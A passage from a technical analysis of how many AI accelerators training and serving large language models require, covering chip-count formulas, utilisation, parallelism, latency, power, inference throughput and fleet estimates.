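The specification of an announced chip can change. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported at the end of October that Nvidia had edited Rubin's specifications. According to PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait*, memory bandwidth fell from 22 to 19.2 TB per second while arithmetic speed stayed the same. With 450 tokens in the example layer, arithmetic takes 3.5 microseconds. Data movement would have taken 3.4 microseconds at the bandwidth Nvidia first announced, so arithmetic would have limited the running time. It takes 3.9 microseconds at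 the revised bandwidth, which makes memory the limit instead.

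## From one accelerator to a training cluster

On a single chip, the 2019 word model would need 84 years for one pass through its data. A developer who wants a model within months has to spread the work over many accelerators. A simple formula gives their number:

chips = total FLOPs ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × seconds)

Utilisation has to account for all the time chips lose waiting for memory and for one another, recomputing activations, and sitting idle when a machine in the cluster fails.

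As an example, *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open language model with 70 billion parameters, estimates that pretraining took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. Suppose a developer wants to repeat this in 90 days on H100s, with a 16-bit peak of 990 TFLOP/s and 40% utilisation:

6.74 × 10^24 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10^6) ≈ 2,190 chips

At 20% utilisation, the developer would need 4,380 chips. The developer chooses the deadline and can calculate the FLOPs fairly accurately, so most of the error in a chip count comes from the peak speed and the utilisation.

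### Peak speeds that do not match

*The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz et al., 2025) uses this formula to estimate whether Brazil and Mexico could afford to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. It assumes 3 × 10^24 FLOP and 55.2% utilisation. It uses a peak of 2,000 TFLOP/s for Nvidia's H100 and 312 TFLOP/s for the older A100, but the H100 figure is for 8-bit numbers and the A100 figure is for 16-bit numbers.

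Both are dense speeds. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, also give 2,000 TFLOP/s for dense 8-bit multiplication on the H100. Nvidia advertises almost the same number for 16-bit arithmetic on matrices in which half the entries are zero, so a forecaster can't tell from the figure alone which speed it is. The table applies the formula with each peak speed, using the study's prices of $33,000 for an H100 and $12,000 for an A100.

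| Chip and format | Peak TFLOP/s | Chips for 90 days | Chips for 150 days | Price of chips for 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 2,000 | 350 | 210 | $11.5 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 990 | 706 | 424 | $23.3 million |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 2,240 | 1,344 | $26.9 million |

(The study's text gives about 350 H100s for the 150-day schedule, but its formula gives that number for 90 days.)

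Malagon and colleagues concluded that H100s would cost less than half as much as A100s and that hardware efficiency determines whether such a project is affordable. When both chips compute in 16 bits, the H100s cost only 13% less, so most of the advantage comes from the number format.

The comparison is reasonable in principle, since developers do train in 8 bits, as DeepSeek did with V3. But it assumes that a chip uses the same share of its 8-bit peak as of its 16-bit peak. An H100's peak doubles from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. In tests on consumer GPUs, however, *LLMQ* (2025) found that 8-bit arithmetic sped up the training of sufficiently large models by about 50%. If the H100 also sped up by 50%, the 90-day run would need about 470 of them.

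The utilisation figure must also be used with the peak it was measured against. *CCL-Bench 1.0* always measures utilisation against the 16-bit peak. A run with 60% utilisation on that basis has 30% utilisation against its 8-bit peak, which is twice as high. Using either figure with its own peak gives the right number of chips, but combining the 60% with the 8-bit peak would give half that number.

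### Dividing up the 2019 word model

Hestness and colleagues calculated what it would take to finish one epoch of their revised word model in a week. They based the calculation on the 2019 target chip, which has 32 GB of memory and 56 GB per second links to other chips.

| Stage | Chips | Samples per batch | Memory needed per chip | Days per epoch | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofline estimate | 1 | 128 | 114 GB | 2,707 | 80% |
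| With cache correction | 1 | 128 | 114 GB | 4,671 | 46% |
| 1,024 copies of the model | 1,024 | 131,072 | 126 GB | 6.2 | 34% |
| 512 copies instead | 512 | 65,536 | 126 GB | 11.1 | 38% |
| Each copy split by layer | 2,048 | 65,536 | 60, 17, 17 and 32 GB | 7.2 | 14.5% |
| Word table split as well | 2,048 | 65,536 | 32, 31, 31 and 32 GB | 7.2 | 14.5% |

Multiplying chips, days and utilisation gives about 2,150 in every row, the number of days one chip would need to do the arithmetic at peak speed. This helps catch errors. The 4,071 days misprinted in the paper's table, for example, would give only 1,870.

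The researchers began with data parallelism, in which every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own subbatch. At the end of each step, an exchange called an all-reduce adds up the chips' gradients and gives every chip the total, so that all the copies make the same update. In the version used here, the chips form a ring and pass pieces of the gradient around it. Each chip receives about twice the gradient's size in data, however many chips take part.

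With this exchange included, 1,024 chips finish an epoch in 6.2 days, which meets the deadline. They would take 4.6 days without it. However, the batch has grown to 131,072 samples, while the largest batches in earlier work held about 32,000. The researchers thought batches of 32,000 to 128,000 might become feasible with future techniques.

The plan also fails on memory, because each copy needs 126 GB and each chip has 32 GB. So the researchers went back to 512 copies and used layer parallelism, putting each of a copy's four layers on a separate chip. This quadruples the number of chips but makes training only 1.5 times as fast, since a layer often has to wait for the output of the one below. The chip with the table that converts words into numbers still needed 60 GB, so they moved parts of the table to the two chips with the most free memory.

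The roofline estimate alone gives 387 chips for a one-week epoch. The full design uses 2,048, or 5.3 times as many, and takes slightly longer than a week. If each chip had 128 GB of memory, each of the 1,024 model copies would have fitted on one chip, so the smaller memory doubled the size of the cluster.

A forecaster therefore also needs to divide the training memory by the memory of one chip, which gives the minimum number of chips whatever the deadline. *Scaling Intelligence* (Tithi, Abuhatzera and colleagues, 2025), a study of data centre design from Intel and Georgia Tech, estimates that holding GPT-4's parameters, gradients and optimiser state takes about 461 A100s with 80 GB each. The Brazil and Mexico plan has enough memory, because DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters take 10.7 TB at 16 bytes each and even 210 H100s have 16.8 TB.

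### Pipelines, split matrices and experts

Today's developers combine several ways of dividing a model. Pipeline parallelism improves on the layer parallelism of 2019. If a batch passes through four chips in one piece, each chip is idle three quarters of the time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches, so that the first chip can start on the next microbatch while the second chip works on the previous one. With N stages and m microbatches,

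idle share = (N − 1) ÷ (N − 1 + m)

Using 16 microbatches reduces the idle time of four chips from 75% to 16%. The 2019 word model could not have used this many, because its subbatch of 128 samples would leave only 8 in each microbatch. The recurrent models need more than 70 samples per microbatch to keep the arithmetic units busy, whereas a transformer can keep them busy with a single sequence of 4,096 tokens.

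Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also describe a newer schedule that removes the idle time. During the backward pass, other chips are waiting only for the gradients of the activations, so a chip can postpone computing the gradients of the parameters until it would otherwise be idle. This requires at least 2N − 1 microbatches and about twice the memory.

Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices across chips. Each chip multiplies its part to get a partial result, and an all-reduce adds the partial results together. This happens several times in every layer, and the next operation can't start until the exchange finishes. Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism within a group of chips that share fast links. In an H100 system, eight chips exchange data at 450 GB per second each, while the network between groups carries about 50 GB per second per chip.

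Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different chips. Each token's activations travel to the chips that hold its experts and back.

Combining the methods reduces traffic. For a large dense model, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated that the best way to use 16 times as many chips is to double the number of copies, double the number of pipeline stages and split the matrices four times as finely.

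### Will communication overtake computation?

Pati and colleagues studied how the balance between arithmetic and communication changes as transformers grow. In tensor parallelism, let H be the model's width, SL the sequence length, B the number of sequences and TP the number of chips that share each matrix. The arithmetic per chip in one layer is proportional to H · SL · B · (H + SL)/TP. The chips must add up arrays of H · SL · B numbers, however finely they split the matrices. Dividing one by the other gives

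arithmetic per byte exchanged ∝ (H + SL)/TP

Wider models and longer sequences therefore raise the ratio of arithmetic to bytes, while finer splits lower it. A model that is 4,096 wide, trained on 1,024-token sequences and split 16 ways, has a ratio of 320. A model four times wider, with sequences twice as long and a 64-way split, has a ratio of 288. The larger model does slightly less arithmetic per byte because it needs a finer split to fit in memory.

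In data parallelism, the ratio is proportional to SL · B, the number of tokens that each copy of the model processes in a step. For each token, the backward pass takes four FLOPs per parameter. The all-reduce moves about four bytes per parameter in 16-bit numbers, regardless of the number of tokens. On an H100 with a 50 GB per second link, the arithmetic takes as long as the exchange at

990 trillion ÷ 50 billion ≈ 20,000 tokens

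With fewer tokens per copy, the backward pass can no longer hide the exchange.

To estimate actual running times, Pati and colleagues profiled a training step of BERT, a small transformer from 2018, on an AMD MI210 accelerator, and measured all-reduces on a group of four. They then scaled up the time of each operation. For example, the time for a matrix multiplication grows with the square of the width. The scaled times differed from measurements by an average of about 15% for matrix multiplication, 11% for all-reduce and 7% for normalisation. This method let them study 196 configurations with about 1/2,100 of the resources needed to run them all. However, their projections cover matrices split over as many as 256 chips, but they had tested only four.

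They found that exchanges in tensor parallelism would take 20–50% of training time for large models on hardware like theirs. Between 2018 and 2020, two manufacturers' chips became five and seven times faster, but their links became only 2 and 1.7 times faster. If chips outpaced links by another factor of two, these exchanges would take 30–65% of the time, and a factor of four would raise this to 40–75%. With a factor of four, the gradient exchange in data parallelism would also take 80–210% as long as the computation meant to hide it.

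Link speeds have since kept up with arithmetic speeds better than in those scenarios. From the H100 to the GB200, 16-bit arithmetic became 2.5 times faster per GPU and the fast links became twice as fast, so the ratio of arithmetic speed to link speed rose by only about 25%. Nvidia also increased the number of GPUs in each group connected by fast links from 8 to 72.

Models changed too. Tithi and colleagues simulated two sparse models and one dense one on clusters of up to 65,536 chips, choosing the best combination of methods for each cluster. They report the average share of time in which chips wait for communication:

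| Model | Fast groups of 8 chips | Fast groups of 64 chips | Equally fast links everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 1.8 trillion parameters | 78% | 29% | 26% |
| Sparse, 29 trillion parameters | 72% | 46% | 30% |
| Dense, 175 billion parameters | 7% | 10% | 9% |

The share for the dense model is far below the range that Pati and colleagues projected. That model is much smaller than their largest, and the simulation allowed pipeline parallelism, which they had left out. The shares for the sparse models on groups of eight are at or above the top of the range, mostly because of traffic between experts. Pati and colleagues had warned that experts would add communication, but their figures don't include it.

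Both sets of results are projections. Tithi and colleagues checked their simulator against runs on 64 H100s and found errors below 10%, but most of the clusters they simulated are hundreds of times larger. The table's columns also differ in chips as well as group size. The chips in the second and third columns have 4.6 times the arithmetic speed and over five times the memory of those in the first.

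Memory capacity may be as important as the network. When Tithi and colleagues simulated the 1.8-trillion-parameter model on 512 chips with 80 GB each, tensor and expert parallelism accounted for 79% of the running time. With 640 GB per chip, this fell to 1.6% because the model no longer had to be split so finely. Limited memory per chip was also a problem for the 2019 word model.

These simulations also show that a forecaster can't put a future chip's peak speed into the formula and keep today's utilisation. On 8,192 chips, making the arithmetic eight times faster without changing the memory or network raised the throughput of the 1.8-trillion-parameter model by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.7. With constant utilisation, the formula would therefore give about a fifth of the chips needed.

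### Utilisation in real training runs

The formula can also be solved for the utilisation of a past training run. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of GPT-4, but Tithi and colleagues cite estimates of 13 trillion tokens and about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. In their reconstruction, each token uses two experts of 111 billion parameters each and about 55 billion parameters in the attention layers. On these figures, training would have taken 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, at a utilisation of 32–36%.

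Utilization was much lower in a more recent run, the pretraining of Beam. Beam is an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from October 2026 with 501 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), pretraining on Nvidia's B300 reached 21% of the dense 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s while it ran steadily. Slow periods after restarts reduced average throughput by about a seventh, to 18% of peak. At 21%, each chip delivered about 470 TFLOP/s, less than half the peak of the older H100.

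Beam uses only about one parameter in 21 for each token. Its sparsity probably explains part of the low utilisation, because each expert receives few tokens and the experts exchange a lot of data. For a run of 10^26 FLOP on B300s in 100 days, the choice of utilisation figure matters a great deal:

| Utilisation | Source of the figure | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 55.2% | Assumption in the Brazil and Mexico study | 9,300 |
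| 34% | Estimate for GPT-4 | 15,100 |
| 21% | Beam, running steadily | 24,500 |
| 18% | Beam, including slow periods after restarts | 28,600 |

Very small models also use chips poorly. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports 12.4% utilisation for a 160-million-parameter model on four H100s, because fixed overheads such as starting each operation took up much of the time. Utilisation was highest for the medium-sized models in this family and fell again at 6 billion parameters. A test on a small model can therefore underestimate a large model's utilisation, or overestimate it if the large model has to be split over many chips.

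*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the typical loss from exchanging parameters and gradients at about 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and the loss from idle time in a four-stage pipeline at 15–25%. If a single chip reaches 80% of its peak, these two losses would leave 51–61% of peak. This is close to what Malagon and colleagues assumed, but it excludes losses from sparse models, failures or poor placement. On a 512-GPU cluster, assigning a job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower because of network congestion.

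A developer who knows the cluster can predict its speed much more accurately. *Analyzing Communication Predictability in LLM Training* (2025) found that utilisation during the computing phase was about the same on one GPU as in groups of 16, 32 and 64, provided each GPU had the same amount of the model and the same microbatch. So a developer can measure the computing phase on one GPU and add the communication time separately. *MoFa* (2025) describes a performance model that also includes the overhead of protecting a run against failures. Its estimates for a 70-billion-parameter model were off by 0.4% on 128 GPUs and by 2.35% on 1,024.

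Outside forecasters rarely have the details needed for such accuracy, including how the developer divides the model. In a simulation of 65,536 chips in groups of eight, Tithi and colleagues found that performance varied by up to 80% among the 5,000 best configurations. For a run several years away, a range of about 20% to 50% is easier to defend than a single figure.

### How large a batch can usefully be

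The formula implies that twice as many chips finish a run in half the time. This holds only while each step contains enough work for all of them, which depends on the batch size.

A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but the benefit diminishes. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use an approximation from earlier research:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

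At the critical batch size, a training step makes half of the maximum progress. Doubling the batch size raises this to two thirds, so each step takes twice the computation but makes only a third more progress.

The critical batch grows during training and is larger for better models, but researchers disagree on how fast it grows with training computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume an exponent of 1/6 and cite another group's measurement of 0.33. If computation grows a hundredfold, the batch grows by a factor of 2.2 or 4.6. To finish in the same time, the developer needs a hundred times as many chips, so each chip's share of the batch shrinks by a factor of 46 or 22.

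A cluster of H100s training on a batch of 4 million tokens can run about 200 copies of the model before the gradient exchange slows it down, because each copy needs at least 20,000 tokens. If each copy occupies 64 chips, the limit is roughly 13,000 chips. The developer can use more chips by splitting each copy over more than 64, but this adds traffic within the copy.

### Bandwidth and latency

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph combined these constraints to find the largest training run that would fit into three months. On H100 clusters with ordinary networks, utilisation starts to fall at about 10^28 FLOP, roughly eleven times the estimated training compute of GPT-6 Astra. Faster links between groups of chips would raise this threshold to about 10^30 FLOP.

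Adding chips beyond that point still speeds up training, but each one helps less. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation might fall in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of chips. Sixteen times as many chips would then halve utilisation and make training eight times faster.

Latency, the delay before an operation or a message can finish however small it is, sets a harder limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume at least 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and its communication. A model with 100 blocks has to perform 400 of these one after another in each step, which takes 3.6 milliseconds on any number of chips. Larger runs have more steps and so less time for each:

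| Training computation | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Steps, at 4 million tokens each | Time per step in a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 58 trillion | 14 million | 540 ms |
| 10^29 FLOP | 580 trillion | 144 million | 54 ms |
| 10^31 FLOP | 5,800 trillion | 1.4 billion | 5.4 ms |

At 10^31 FLOP, the delays take up two thirds of each step. Runs much larger than this can't finish in three months, even with unlimited chips.

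These thresholds are uncertain by one or two orders of magnitude because they depend on the square of the ratio of batch size to the number of layers. Tithi and colleagues assume a batch of 34 million tokens, about eight times larger. If a batch of that size still trains efficiently, the thresholds rise about seventyfold. But developers now often train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. At 120 tokens per parameter, the same computation takes 2.4 times as many steps, which leaves less time for each step.

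A larger batch doesn't solve the network problem by itself. Even with a batch of 34 million tokens, Tithi and colleagues found that total throughput on groups of eight chips peaked at 16,384 chips and then declined. With groups of 64, it levelled off without collapsing, up to 65,536 chips. For planning over the next few years, the size of the fast groups is a more pressing constraint than the latency limit.

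### Power for the largest runs

A large cluster also needs a lot of electricity. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and cooling and other equipment add to this. Malagon and colleagues budget about 1.2 kilowatts per H100 for their 90-day run. Using the 16-bit peak would double the number of chips and raise the cluster's load from 0.41 to 0.83 megawatts. This is still below the 1 megawatt they consider practical without upgrading the local grid, so the change of format weakens their conclusion about power less than their conclusion about cost.

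The largest training runs are on another scale. In a white paper with the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), Epoch AI forecast that they will draw 4–16 gigawatts by 2030. At the time of the forecast, the largest runs drew just over 100 megawatts. The researchers started from growth in training computation of four- to fivefold a year and divided it by the growth in energy efficiency and in the length of runs. With 40% better efficiency a year and runs that get 15% longer, this gives

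4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15) ≈ 2.8

so power would grow about 2.8-fold a year. Epoch AI's range is 2.2- to 2.9-fold, and the lower figure is the historical trend.

As a rough check, the chip-count formula gives 39 million H100s for a run of 10^29 FLOP in 100 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at 30% utilisation. At 1.2 kilowatts each, they would draw about 46 gigawatts. If efficiency improved by 40% a year for eight years after the H100's release in 2022, the same run would need about 3 gigawatts. At 26% a year, the rate Epoch AI found for a broader set of chips, it would need about 7 gigawatts.

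The forecast depends heavily on continued growth in computation. If the record for training computation kept growing at its recent pace of about 1.7-fold a year, better chips and longer runs would provide nearly all of the growth, and the power needed for the largest run would rise by less than 10% a year. The length of runs adds uncertainty, because a developer unwilling to train for longer must either build a bigger cluster or settle for less computation.

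Epoch AI did not model in detail whether the electricity industry could supply this much power by 2030. But a training run doesn't have to draw it all at one site. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several data centre campuses. Splitting a run this way reduces the power needed at each site, but some of the data passing between chips has to travel much farther.

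## Accelerators for running models, and the total fleet

A developer with enough chips for its largest training run still needs chips to serve the finished model and run experiments. In 2025 OpenAI split its computing capacity about evenly between serving and research, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A forecast based only on the final training run would have missed most of the company's fleet.

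### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

A language model handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the chip processes all the input tokens together. In decode, it generates the output one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. During prefill, the chip also calculates two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in every layer. Later tokens use these to draw information from earlier ones. The chip stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

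Prefill resembles the forward pass of training, since the chip reads the parameters once and applies them to thousands of tokens. Decode has the same weakness as the recurrent networks of 2019, which reread their parameters for every word. Serving many people at once helps, as a larger subbatch helped those networks, because one reading of the parameters then produces a token for each person. But each request has its own KV cache, which the chip must read in full for every token it generates, so a larger batch doesn't reduce the cache traffic per token.

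### The calculation for one rack

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how many tokens the world's chips could generate with a model like Kimi K2.6, which has a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The hardware is Nvidia's GB200 rack, whose 72 GPUs have a combined peak of 720 PFLOP/s (quadrillion FLOP per second) in 4-bit arithmetic and 360 PFLOP/s in 8-bit, with a total memory bandwidth of 576 TB per second. A typical request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

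For each token, the chip performs

parameter FLOPs = 2 · active parameters = 64 billion

attention FLOPs = 2 · (d_k + d_v) · context · heads · layers

where d_k and d_v are the lengths of a key and a value. Kimi has 61 layers with 64 attention heads each, and both lengths are 128, so attention takes 2 million FLOPs per token of context. The context averages 4,000 tokens during prefill, which makes 8 billion. With parameters in 4 bits and attention in 8, prefill takes

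8,000 · (64 billion ÷ 720 quadrillion + 8 billion ÷ 360 quadrillion) = 0.89 ms

of the whole rack's arithmetic per request. Reading the trillion parameters, at half a byte each, takes another 0.87 ms, but only once for the whole batch.

In decode, the rack reads those 500 GB again for each of the 1,000 output tokens, which adds up to 868 ms. It also reads each request's KV cache. At about 35 KB per token and an average context of 8,500 tokens, this is 299 MB per step, or 0.52 ms per request over 1,000 steps. Adding up both stages gives:

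| Stage | Arithmetic per request | Data per request | Data shared by the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 0.89 ms | 0.0005 ms | 0.87 ms |
| Decode, 1,000 tokens | 0.28 ms | 0.52 ms | 868 ms |
| Both | 1.17 ms | 0.52 ms | 869 ms |

With 100 requests, prefill needs 89 ms for arithmetic and less than 1 ms for moving data, while decode needs 28 ms for arithmetic and 920 ms for moving data. Decode stays limited by bandwidth however many requests the rack handles, because each request adds more time for reading its cache than for arithmetic.

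Serving software can exploit this mismatch with chunked prefill, which processes the input of new requests while decode is waiting for memory. If the overlap is perfect, a batch of B requests takes

the larger of 1.17B ms and (869 + 0.52B) ms

Reading the parameters and doing the arithmetic take equal time at a batch of about 1,340 requests. Below that number, a larger batch raises throughput because more requests share each reading of the parameters. Above it, arithmetic is the limit, so a larger batch makes each request take longer without raising throughput.

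Epoch AI puts the crossover at about 870 simultaneous users. It rounds prefill to 1 ms and uses 0.5 ms for the arithmetic in decode, although its earlier step gives 0.3 ms. With 0.3 ms, the crossover is about 1,090, and the rest of the gap comes from rounding. The crossover is this sensitive because it depends on the difference between two similar numbers.

The design of the attention mechanism matters far more than such slips. Kimi compresses the keys and values it stores. Uncompressed, they would take about 1 MB per token, 28 times as much, and reading the cache would take 15 ms per request instead of 0.52 ms. With compression, however, decode does roughly four times as much attention arithmetic, because the chip works directly on the compressed numbers. A forecaster who knows a future model's parameter count but not its attention design could therefore greatly misestimate serving capacity.

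Developers also speed up decode with speculative decoding. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass and keeps the ones that match its own predictions. Reading the parameters and cache once can then produce several tokens. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decode speed at a given batch size but raises total throughput only 1.6- to 2-fold, because it doesn't speed up prefill.

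### From peak speeds to real ones

The researchers checked how far real systems fall short of these figures using InferenceX, a public benchmark that, according to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, measures serving speed across different accelerators and software. They compared the theoretical model with 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core design as K2.6. The theoretical model overestimated throughput fivefold on average, though by less in the fastest runs. It fit best when it assumed 65% of peak arithmetic, 30% of peak bandwidth and a fixed delay of 5 ms per token. The low bandwidth figure also accounts for the time spent moving data between GPUs, which the theoretical model leaves out.

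These corrections make the crossover near 870 irrelevant to a real rack. Arithmetic now takes 1.80 ms per request and reading the cache takes 1.73 ms, so the two limits meet only at tens of thousands of requests. Even with Epoch AI's rounded figures, they would meet at about 4,500. In practice, how long people are willing to wait limits the batch size.

Epoch AI assumes that each user expects at least 35 tokens per second, so 1,000 tokens must arrive within 28.6 seconds. Fixed delays take 5 of those seconds, and reading the parameters takes 2.9. The remaining 20.7 seconds are enough to read the caches of about 12,000 requests. At 35 tokens per second each, that makes 420,000 tokens per second, compared with the article's figure of 400,000.

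The same steps work for longer inputs:

| Input tokens | Arithmetic per request, at peak | Cache reads per request, at peak | Requests per rack, corrected | Output tokens per second per rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 1.17 ms | 0.52 ms | 12,000 | 420,000 |
| 25,000 | 4.6 ms | 1.6 ms | 3,300 | 116,000 |
| 128,000 | 60 ms | 7.8 ms | 260 | 9,000 |

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 of these racks and 21,000 of the newer GB300 racks, which have the same bandwidth and 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed. Epoch AI estimates their combined output at 20 billion tokens per second for the shortest input length, 6 billion for the middle one and 500 million for the longest. Scaling the table's figures up to all these racks, with an allowance for the faster ones, gives 20 billion, 6 billion and 440–520 million. The two sets of figures should differ more than this, because Epoch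 AI included speculative decoding and the table leaves it out.

Neither version has been tested directly at this scale. The fastest Kimi runs in the benchmark used systems much smaller than a full rack, so the totals extend the fit beyond its measured range. The totals also cover only about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity at the time, and the designs of the leading closed models are unknown.

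### Long conversations and reused caches

The calculation treats every request as new. But a coding agent resends its growing conversation to the model many times, and the software can keep the KV cache from the previous turn. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long, multi-turn agent work now dominates commercial serving. In its benchmark, more than 95% of input tokens were already in the cache.

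After the corrections for efficiency, this makes memory bandwidth the limit instead of arithmetic. In the single-turn calculation, a request with 128,000 input tokens spends 95% of its arithmetic on prefill. If 95% of the input is already in the cache, only 6,400 tokens need processing, and the arithmetic falls from 60 ms to 8 ms per request. The cache reads in decode still take 7.8 ms. With the same corrections, a rack could handle about 790 such requests instead of 260 and generate about 28,000 tokens per second instead of 9,000.

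Reuse also requires storing the caches between turns. At 128,000 tokens, each cache takes about 4.5 GB. The caches for a million open conversations of that length would fill all the memory of about 350 GB200 racks, or 25,000 GPUs, unless the operator moved idle caches to cheaper storage.

### How many tokens people want

Supply can be calculated, but demand has to be estimated from rough proxies. Google recently reported that it processes 1.2 billion tokens per second across its products. The newsletter Exponential View estimated 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for all providers, or about 5 billion per second.

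These counts almost certainly include input tokens, while the capacity figures count only output. A fleet that generates 20 billion tokens per second in response to 8,000-token inputs also processes 160 billion input tokens per second. Counting both, the Blackwell racks could handle about 180 billion tokens per second at the shortest input length, 156 billion at the middle one and 65 billion at the longest. Worldwide traffic of 5 billion tokens per second would use 3–8% of this capacity, depending on input length. Comparing that traffic with the 6 billion output tokens per second at the middle length would wrongly suggest that the fleet was nearly full.

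The other proxy asks what would happen if software engineers everywhere used AI as heavily as those at the most enthusiastic companies. There are about 30 million of them, and in a 2025 survey 47% of developers used AI daily, which makes 14 million people. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, and Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day. With 25 input tokens for each output token, this comes to:

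| Basis | Output tokens per person per day | For 14 million engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's average use | 1 million | 160 million per second |
| Apple's limit, at Claude Opus 4.7 prices | 5 million | 820 million per second |
| Apple's limit, at Kimi K2.6 prices | 25 million | 4.1 billion per second |

The highest figure is 25 times the lowest, and the choice of price alone accounts for a factor of five. The highest figure is also a poor guide to actual use, since $300 is a ceiling and perhaps few engineers reach it. Meta's average could be too low for engineers because it includes the company's other staff.

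Growth rates look easier to compare. Google's token count and the worldwide estimate had both been rising about tenfold a year, while Epoch AI expected serving capacity for a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold. At those rates, if capacity started at 6 billion output tokens per second, engineers' demand would exceed it in under five months from a starting level of 4 billion, or in just over three years from 200 million.

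Later figures suggest that supply may keep up with demand for longer. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. If capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, a shortage would begin after about six months from one of the same two starting points and after more than four years from the other.

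All of these dates assume that the computation required per token stays the same, but it varies between models and changes over time. Token counts combine requests to tiny models with requests to the largest ones. Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million output tokens and GPT-5.5 costs 7.5 times as much, so the researchers guess that Kimi is significantly smaller. If so, the same racks would generate far fewer tokens with GPT-5.5. On the other hand, Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. If the average token needed only a third as much computation each year, tenfold growth in tokens would require just 3.3 times as many chips, and supply could roughly keep up.

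Cheaper tokens also create new uses, so it would be wrong to simply subtract efficiency gains from demand. GPU rental prices are a more direct sign of scarcity. They rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), and Anthropic reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. Capacity was therefore short at the prices of the time, but it's unclear how much of the pressure came from serving, since the same companies were also buying capacity for research.

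### Adding up one company's fleet

Research takes much more computation than the final training runs. Developers use it to test designs at small scale, generate training data and run experiments that never become products. Epoch AI compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, and found that final training runs made up a minority of research computation at all three. A forecaster who knows the capacity needed for final runs can therefore scale it up:

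total fleet = capacity for final runs ÷ (their share of research × research's share of the total)

If final runs take a quarter of research computation and research takes half of the total, the fleet is eight times as large as the final runs require.

The fleet can also be estimated from total power capacity. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this into chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling. An H100 with its share of the servers and other equipment draws about 1,450 watts. A GB200 GPU draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, a measure based on peak 8-bit arithmetic. The mix averages roughly 890 H100-equivalents per megawatt, or 1.74 million in total. A separate estimate, from OpenAI's reported $16.3 billion cloud bill, gives 1.64 million.

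The following breakdown divides the total fleet by use. The equal split between research and serving comes from OpenAI's reported spending, while the one-quarter share for final runs is only an illustration.

| Use | Share | H100-equivalents | Range implied by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 1/8 | 220,000 | 160,000–270,000 |
| Experiments and other research | 3/8 | 650,000 | 470,000–820,000 |
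| Serving | 1/2 | 870,000 | 630,000–1,090,000 |
| Total | 1 | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |

The ranges in the first three rows are too narrow because they reflect only Epoch AI's 90% interval for the total and treat the shares as exact. It is also unclear whether the fleet should include the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which may add as much as 25%.

A quarter of research compute is probably a generous allowance for the final runs. At 30% of their 16-bit peak, 220,000 H100s would perform 5.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, slightly more than the largest training run known at the time.

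The same method converts a serving forecast into a number of chips. A GB200 rack counts as 182 H100-equivalents, so with 25,000-token inputs it generates about 640 tokens per second per H100-equivalent. If all 870,000 of OpenAI's serving chips ran a Kimi-like model with inputs of that length, they could generate about 550 million tokens per second. With 8,000-token inputs, they could generate 2 billion.

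OpenAI's even split does not apply to other companies. Anthropic devoted only about 20% of its spending on computing to serving customers in the first half of 2026. The split also changes over time. OpenAI used more than half of its computation for research in 2024, and Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, argued in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* (2026) that the leading developers were shifting capacity from serving back to research.

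Research computation is also becoming more like serving. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had been doubling roughly every month. This use counts as research spending, but it needs the memory bandwidth of a serving fleet. A forecast of which chips are needed should therefore classify computation by how it runs, though a revenue forecast should still separate customers' use from internal use.

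Epoch AI published the same kind of total for five developers at the end of 2025:

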